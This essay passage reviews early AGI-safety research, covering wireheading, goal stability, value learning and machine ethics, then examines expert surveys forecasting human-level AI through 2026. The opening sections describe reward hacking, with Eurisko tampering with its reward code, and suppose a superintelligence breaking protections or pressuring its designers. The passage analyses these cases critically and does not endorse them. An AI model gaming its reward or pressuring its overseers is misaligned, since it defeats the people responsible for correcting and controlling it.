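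Lenat moved the code for the reward out of Eurisko's reach. Yampolskiy thought this would work for weak systems, but that a superintelligent one would probably break the protection or put pressure on its designers. He saw similar problems with the other remedies. If the reward function resets itself after a while, the agent can edit it again. Competition might eliminate machines that wirehead, but a single dominant machine has no competitors. An agent that learns its utility function from observation may learn the wrong one.

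Many researchers believed that advanced machines would avoid wireheading by themselves. Yudkowsky gave the example of Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he judges the pill by his current values. Omohundro had similarly argued that a chess machine would not simply increase its own count of wins, because it could see that doing so wins no games.

Yampolskiy replied that Gandhi knows what the pill does, whereas a real agent would have to work it out. If it could predict the consequences of changing itself with 99% accuracy, one decision in a hundred would still be wrong, and a machine that makes trillions of decisions a second would go wrong as soon as it started running.

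This argument is too quick, because hardly any of those decisions would be about rewriting the machine's goals. If errors are independent, the machine has about a 90% chance of getting ten such decisions all right, and about a 37% chance with a hundred. A machine that knew its own error rate would have good reason to leave its goals alone. Still, Yampolskiy only needs the weaker conclusion that intelligence is no guarantee, which seems right.

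An agent can also produce terrible results by doing exactly what people ask. A machine told to make all people happy could satisfy the order by killing everyone, since no unhappy people would remain. Yampolskiy suggested that an artificial language without ambiguity could help, but he conceded that a more formal order has more chances for a critical mistake.

### Keeping good goals, or learning them

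Ben Goertzel's paper was about how a machine could keep good goals while making itself far more intelligent. His design, GOLEM (Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture), puts a fixed frame around a changing program. Goertzel had sketched such a frame in *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010). That title comes from a friend's remark that a self-modifying machine needs a traditional Chinese parent to nag it about its original goals.

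The parent is a "goal evaluator" outside the machine, which scores possible future worlds. Inside the machine, a search program looks for better versions of the operating program, and a predictor estimates the world each version would lead to. A tester checks the predictor against records of the past, and a controlling program installs the version with the highest expected score. The search program and the predictor can also improve, but the tester and the controller stay fixed. If the goal includes preserving this arrangement, the machine has no reason to dismantle it.

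Goertzel thought someone could probably prove this, assuming that the evaluator does its job and nobody interferes with the hardware, but he put his own proof aside partway through. The second assumption leaves out the accidents and attacks that Orseau and Ring wanted to restore to the theory. Goertzel wrote that the first assumption is the weak point. The evaluator has to judge worlds its builders never imagined. If it never changes, its goals may stop making sense, and if a second evaluator updates it, that evaluator's goals must also come from somewhere. Goertzel considered tying the evaluator to humanity's combined opinions, but a superhuman machine would change what people want.

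Goertzel had told Muehlhauser in 2012 that intelligent systems tend to drift away from their goals. GOLEM would prevent this only for machines built in a particular way. He was still working on the problem in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024), where he looks for systems that can improve themselves in unforeseen ways yet preserve certain critical features. The title now includes controlled change as an alternative to stability.

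GOLEM needs good goals to start with. Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, wanted an "infant" machine to learn such goals from more mature agents, such as people. They modified AIXI so that rewards only start the learning. The agent works out which states of the world the rewards indicate and then values those states for their own sake, so seizing control of the reward signal would no longer help it.

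Potapov and Rodionov tested a much simpler agent in a small simulated world. Each move earns a random "somatic" reward between 0 and 1, which stands for bodily pleasure. One state is dangerous, and an agent that passes through it loses 100 points of "social" reward, which stands for a teacher's disapproval. After training, the social reward stops and the somatic rewards change at random. An ordinary learner then relies only on the new somatic rewards, while their agent saves the values it learned in training and adds them to the new rewards. The table shows the percentage of bad states for each agent in three versions of the world.

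| World | Teacher never stops | Ordinary learner, teacher stops | Agent with saved values, teacher stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 2.1 | 30.2 | 2.1 |
| Partly random | 9.2 | 78.4 | 8.9 |
| Partly random, regular layout | 3.1 | 60.0 | 2.1 |

The saved values did as well as a permanent teacher. But the danger stayed where it had been during training, so the experiment shows that the agent remembered a lesson, but not that it could apply the lesson to a new danger. 2% is also a lot if one mistake could be fatal.

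In a second experiment, the agent had no teacher and inferred what another agent wanted from how often certain states came up after its own actions. The other agent ended up almost as well off as when the first agent received its rewards directly. The theory here assumes that the mature agents have perfect values, which people do not have.

Potapov and Rodionov rejected Hibbard's plan of learning first and acting afterwards, because new people with unknown values keep being born. They also thought it unnecessary, arguing that an infant machine doesn't yet understand the world well enough to form dangerous instrumental goals. That is reassuring only if its values mature at least as fast as its abilities, and nothing in the design ensures this. Potapov and Rodionov admitted that they could not prove their approach safe, but pointed out that people bring up children in much the same way. In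 *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposed remedies, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) nevertheless named value learning and human-like architectures as the two most promising long-term approaches.

### Can reason make a machine moral?

In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) sought a guarantee of protection against an existential threat, which he estimated could allow no more than one error in 10^64 logical operations. The best physical measurements are accurate to only about one part in 10^12, so he gave up on physical locks and turned to mathematics. No machine, however intelligent, can square the circle with ruler and compass, and Kornai hoped to make it impossible in the same way for machines to violate a moral principle.

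His candidate was an argument that the philosopher Alan Gewirth published in 1978. In outline, it runs:

1. I act voluntarily for a purpose that I consider good.
2. I can't pursue any purpose without freedom and well-being, so I must consider these necessary goods.
3. I must therefore claim a right to them.
4. Other agents with purposes have the same right, so I must respect their freedom and well-being as well as my own.

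Kornai notes that freedom and well-being are a subset of Omohundro's drives, so the chess robot could accept the first two steps. Omohundro concludes that it will fight anyone who threatens its power supply, while Gewirth concludes that it must respect the roboticist. Their arguments differ at the third step. It seems possible for a robot to need electricity without supposing that anybody owes it any. Gewirth defends his argument against such objections over 380 pages, and philosophers still disagree about whether he succeeds. Kornai proposed turning Gewirth's argument into a formal proof that a computer can check, but he had not yet done so.

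Even a valid proof would not make violating a right impossible in the way that squaring the circle is impossible. Kornai conceded that people live with contradictions all the time and that a machine might do the same. It might also refuse to count humans as agents, much as people don't count goldfish. He hoped that more rational machines would restrain the others, because accepting sound arguments would give them an evolutionary advantage. Proving this would take another theorem, and he called his remarks about it speculative.

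Brundage argued in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* that building ethics into machines may make good behaviour more likely in some situations but cannot guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. Kornai himself gives an example of such limits, which Gewirth's reasoning mostly ignores. The inventor of freon could not have foreseen all its consequences and had only a finite time to think before releasing it.

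Brundage's argument is most serious for Kornai, who needs certainty, and for the later stages of Omohundro's scaffolding. It matters less for Potapov and Rodionov, who did not promise a proof. Brundage added that even a complete technical solution would not ensure good results for society. Hibbard had the same worry about organisations that might build a machine to serve only themselves.

### Harm to the machines

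Anders Sandberg asked instead what people might do to the machines. Researchers who want to emulate a human brain are likely to practise by emulating the brains of laboratory animals, and he asked whether such an emulation could suffer and would have rights. He proposed reasoning by analogy and treating an emulated animal as one should treat the original. Carl Shulman asked whether people could use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones, in a talk that *[Link] 2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available* lists among the recordings.

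Müller suspected that the issue might reach well beyond emulations. He wondered whether something must be able to feel pleasure and pain to have goals, as opposed to a merely technical utility function. If so, people have ethical obligations to every agent with goals. Shutting down the chess robot or rewriting its goals would then need a moral justification as well as a technical method.

### The editor's doubts

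Müller was not sure that a superintelligence would be an agent with goals. It might lack goals or individuality, perhaps because it had no body or conscious experience. He pointed out that attempts to make a machine friendly, to confine it or to trust in its goodness all assume that it is rather like us. Omohundro's drives also don't apply to a system without goals. Müller accepted that such a system could still be dangerous, but asked what anyone knew about it.

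He also asked whether rigorous work was possible yet. Intelligence isn't a single quantity, so calling a machine "intelligent" gives little information about it, and the AI of the time did not narrow down the possibilities enough. If the machine were far more intelligent than people, they might never understand it, however much they learned. He feared that the work could resemble theology more than science. The papers partly support his concern, since their firmest results are about idealised agents or very small simulations. Müller published them because he thought the stakes justified research even if the chance of disaster was small, and because "cautious progress is better than nothing".

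## When did participants expect human-level AI, and how far can the survey be trusted?

Müller and Bostrom also wanted to know when people expected general AI to arrive. They announced a poll at the Oxford meeting and sent it to the participants about ten days later. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they put the same questions to three other groups. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give these response rates:

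| Group | Invited | Replied | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in AGI-12 and AGI-Impacts | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 10% |

The Oxford participants supplied 42% of the 170 responses. If about 150 people attended, as Müller writes elsewhere, their response rate was 48%. Probably slightly fewer than 170 people responded, because anyone in two groups filled in the form once but was counted in both.

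### The questions

The poll was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom coined the term because people associated "AGI" and "singularity" with particular camps, and they avoided "human-level" because it provoked resistance. They later saw that they should have explained "most", which could refer to most of the professions that exist or to the professions that most working people have. A machine might manage one of these sets long before the other.

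Respondents first ticked the research approaches they thought would contribute most to HLMI, partly so that they would think about what it involves before estimating when it would arrive. They then gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Next they estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions, the survey's version of superintelligence, within 2 years of HLMI and within 30. Finally, they divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity.

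| | Oxford participants | Most-cited authors | Whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2022 | 2024 | 2022 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2040 | 2050 | 2040 |
| 90% chance of HLMI by | 2065 | 2070 | 2075 |
| Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | 90% | 50% | 75% |
| Extremely good outcome | 28% | 20% | 24% |
| On balance good | 25% | 40% | 28% |
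| More or less neutral | 12% | 19% | 17% |
| On balance bad | 12% | 13% | 13% |
| Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | 24% | 8% | 18% |

The figures for the five outcomes are means, and the others are medians.

The Oxford participants and the most-cited authors gave similar dates for human-level AI. The participants' median year for a 50% chance was ten years earlier, but the mean years were almost the same, 2073 and 2072. The means are much later than the medians because some people gave very distant dates, and the form accepted any year up to 5000.

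The two groups disagreed far more about what would follow. The Oxford participants thought superintelligence very likely within 30 years of HLMI, while the most-cited authors gave it even odds. The Oxford participants also rated existential catastrophe three times as likely as the most-cited authors did. Müller and Bostrom call this a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, though they also write that the vast majority of the Oxford participants did technical work. A simpler explanation may be that the participants had just attended a conference with several talks on the dangers of AI, or had come because they were already worried about those dangers.

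### How the sample affects the results

Müller and Bostrom report a 31% chance that the outcome will be bad or extremely bad. The estimate was 36% among the Oxford participants, 35% among those from the 2011 conference, 21% among the most-cited authors and 19% in the Greek association. Giving the four groups equal weight lowers the overall figure to about 28%, and averaging only the last two gives about 20%. None of these overall figures is the correct one, because the four groups together do not represent any particular population.

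The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 for both the whole sample and the Oxford participants, while the medians for the other three groups fell between 2048 and 2050. For a 90% chance, the median was 2075, but Müller and Bostrom left out the 28 respondents who ticked "never", so that date is probably too early to represent the whole sample.

About two-thirds of the responses came from people who had attended a conference Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. The invitation said the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*, and this may have put off people who thought the subject was nonsense. One of those people was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference. He refused to answer and told Müller and Bostrom that even formulating such a questionnaire was biased and "a waste of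 time".

To find out whether sceptics had stayed away, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied, 17 of them most-cited authors and 11 from the 2011 conference, and pressed them by personal email. Only three answered. The two most-cited authors who replied expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the person from the 2011 conference expected it later. Müller and Bostrom found no evidence that non-respondents expected later dates, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for confidence. The result tells us almost nothing, since 25 of the 28 still did not answer, and they are the most likely to share Dreyfus's opinion.

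Müller and Bostrom reply to such doubts that they wanted to "gauge the perception, not to get well-founded predictions". That aim is reasonable, but the survey is a poor guide even to perceptions among AI researchers in general. It is better evidence about the people in Oxford, since most of them answered. Müller and Bostrom also argue that the results are reason enough to study the risks. Their more modest argument, which does not depend on the survey, is that they know of no compelling reason to think that progress will stop, or that superintelligent machines will be good for humanity.

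The survey's dates soon appeared elsewhere with stronger descriptions of the machine. Bostrom included the median dates in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, he kept the same definition but called the machine "human-level machine intelligence", wording that he and Müller had avoided in the questionnaire. In his editorial, *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller wrote that technical experts thought HLMI more likely than not by 2050, and described it as surpassing human ability "in nearly all respects", although respondents had given dates for a much less capable machine.

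### Why predictions about AI fail

The special issue included a paper on how little such dates can be trusted. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) sort predictions by claim and by method. The claim may be a date, an outcome that depends on a condition, a plan, or a general statement about AI, such as that it is impossible. The method may be a causal model, an extended trend, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument, or expert or non-expert judgement. Analysing a prediction this way should reveal its hidden assumptions and leave a claim that events could prove wrong.

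Research on expert judgement gives little reason to trust the dates. Experts do well when they get quick feedback, can break a problem into parts and face similar problems repeatedly. People predicting AGI get almost no feedback, because nobody has built one. Armstrong and his co-authors also distinguish "grind", which needs only enough work, from "insight", which needs a new idea. Managers can estimate grind fairly well, but nobody knows how to predict when an insight will come. In his 2012 talk *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong complained that many forecasters treat insight as if it were grind. They calculate when computers will match the brain's processing power and assume that AGI will follow, without explaining how anyone will make a fast computer intelligent.

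The record of past predictions fits this account. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Excluding dates after 2100, experts' predictions had a standard deviation of 26 years and non-experts' 27, with no sign of convergence. More than a third put AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. The data did not support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

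Armstrong and his co-authors then examined five famous cases:

- **The Dartmouth proposal.** In 1955 the organisers of the first AI conference expected significant progress from ten people in two months. They were leading experts with a carefully divided plan, and they were badly wrong.
- **Dreyfus.** In 1965 he had no special expertise in AI, but he correctly predicted that the optimism would fade and that ambiguity in language would be a serious obstacle. He then went too far by suggesting that digital computers were near their limit.
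- **John Searle's Chinese room.** Searle imagined a man who follows written rules for answering in Chinese without understanding any of it, and argued that a computer running a program does not understand either. This is not a forecast, but his criticisms implied that the symbol-based AI of 1980 would fail, which it largely did.
- **Ray Kurzweil.** Nine volunteers checked the predictions for 2009 that he had made ten years earlier. They rated 42% true or weakly true, which is impressive for such specific claims. Assessments that Kurzweil himself commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 in one case and 127 out of 147 in another.
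- **Omohundro.** Armstrong and his co-authors thought it nearly certain that machines *could* develop the drives he described, but found that he needed further assumptions to show that they very likely *would*.

The verdict on Omohundro resembles Goertzel's complaint that the risk researchers presented possible disasters as likely ones, but some of the people who reached it were FHI's own staff. They still valued Omohundro's argument as a simplified model, rather like supply and demand in economics, and noted that critics' quick refutations had all failed so far.

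The methods that Armstrong and his coauthors propose would not have shown that Dreyfus was more accurate than the Dartmouth group. They admit that, by any reasonable standard, people at the time should have trusted the Dartmouth group. Their main advice is therefore to be less certain, both about predictions that AI will come soon and about predictions that it won't. When asked in 2012 for his own estimate, Armstrong gave an 80% range of 5 to 100 years.

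Ted Goertzel, who had co-written an earlier poll of AGI researchers, instead compared six areas of applied AI in the special issue: heart pacemakers, socialist economic planning, computer-based trading, self-driving cars, surveillance and medicine. In his abstract, which appears in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The path to more general artificial intelligence*, he concludes that the next period would require merging narrow AI with "strong AI", the attempt to build general intelligence. Programmers would need both to get from tools for one task to software agents that act independently in complex environments. According to Müller, Goertzel expected this stage to last at least ten years and more likely 25. He was right that agents would be the next step and that growing computer power and data would help. But six chosen cases are weak evidence for a timetable, and AI companies did not build today's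 agents by adding parts from the cognitive architectures of 2012.

### Other surveys, before and since

Müller and Bostrom compared their results with those of earlier polls. At AGI-09, the 2009 conference in the same series, 21 participants gave median dates for an even chance of a machine passing a third-grade exam (2030), passing for a human in conversation, as the Turing test requires (2040), and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize (2045). At FHI's Winter Intelligence conference in January 2011, 35 participants gave a later date, 2050, for human-level machine intelligence, even though many of the same people attended both conferences. With so few respondents and different questions, the gap between 2040 and 2050 probably means little.

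The choice of audience mattered more. At a 2006 conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting, 41% of those who voted thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought it would take more than 50 years.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* redefined HLMI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Katja Grace and her colleagues did this partly because they feared that earlier respondents had imagined a fairly low level of performance. The median respondent gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 40 years, but when the researchers asked first about particular jobs and then about all occupations, the answer was 90 years. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. This isn't directly comparable with Müller and Bostrom's 18%, which is a mean and so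 can be pulled up by a few very worried people.

The same team repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the date for a 50% chance had been 2060. The 2023 survey's date for a 50% chance of automating all occupations, which sounds like nearly the same thing as HLMI, was 2116. Respondents who named a year for a given probability, as Müller and Bostrom's did, put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. The question format used in 2012 therefore produced a date of about 2040 again, although HLMI now meant a machine that could do every task.

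The newest large panel uses another definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey of experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the panel answered in April and May 2026, and AGI meant outperforming the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Participants estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it did. The median expert answered 2050.

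| Survey | What respondents put a date on | Median or combined forecast | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 (2009) | Passing the Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| Winter Intelligence 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 | 39 |
| Oxford participants (2012) | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | 28 |
| AI Impacts (2016) | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2057 | about 40 |
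| Grace and colleagues (2023) | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 | 24 |
| Forecasting Research Institute (2026) | Most of the panel agreeing that AGI exists | 2050 | 24 |

The last two forecasts fall within the 15-to-25-year range that Armstrong and his co-authors found suspicious. That doesn't make them wrong, since AI has advanced enormously and a timescale that was too short in 1980 may now be too long.

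Researchers have also become more willing to slow AI development, a proposal Wang rejected in 2012. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Only one of the participants' three median dates for HLMI, 2022, has passed. They gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by then, so they thought it 90% likely that it would not, and it did not. The date by which they gave it a 50% chance is still 14 years away.

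Recent progress suggests that many forecasts were too cautious. Armstrong's example of an insight that nobody could put a date on was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI (November 2026) reported that Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had proved it with the company's AI, Claude. The researchers Grace and her colleagues surveyed in 2023 had expected AI to take 27 years to solve such a problem, but AI took three. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that even in 2025, a quarter of the experts in one survey saw only a 30% chance of it by 2040.

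The Remote Labor Index is a closer test of HLMI, though, because HLMI is about jobs. AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and the score is the share of results that evaluators judge at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues reported in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) that the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

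This score is hard to reconcile with HLMI as Grace and her colleagues define it, since a machine that could do every task better than people would not fall short on more than half of the projects. The score does not settle whether HLMI exists in Müller and Bostrom's sense, because the index covers work that freelancers can do remotely, while "most human professions" presumably includes nurses, cooks and electricians. The index also counts projects instead of professions, so an agent could reach 41.3% by doing nearly everything in some fields and nearly nothing in others, or by doing the easier part of the work in every field. Its standard is higher in one respect, since the agent has to match a paid professional and the survey specifies only "a typical human". Someone who takes that phrase to mean an average person attempting the job could argue that AI has already met the standard in most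 desk work, though someone who takes it to mean an average member of the profession would probably disagree.

The respondents' views on methods are easier to judge. They could choose several approaches, and 47.9% chose cognitive science, followed by integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from neuroscience at 42.0% each. Artificial neural networks came fourth with 39.6%, faster hardware fifth with 37.3% and large datasets sixth with 35.5%. The leading systems of 2026 are mostly a combination of these last three. Whole brain emulation got 46% among the Oxford participants and no votes from the most-cited authors, who look right so far. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant connection between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave.

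It is still unclear whose dates deserve the most trust. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it and superforecasters had underestimated it even more. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. But accuracy over a year or two may not carry over to forecasts of when HLMI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later.
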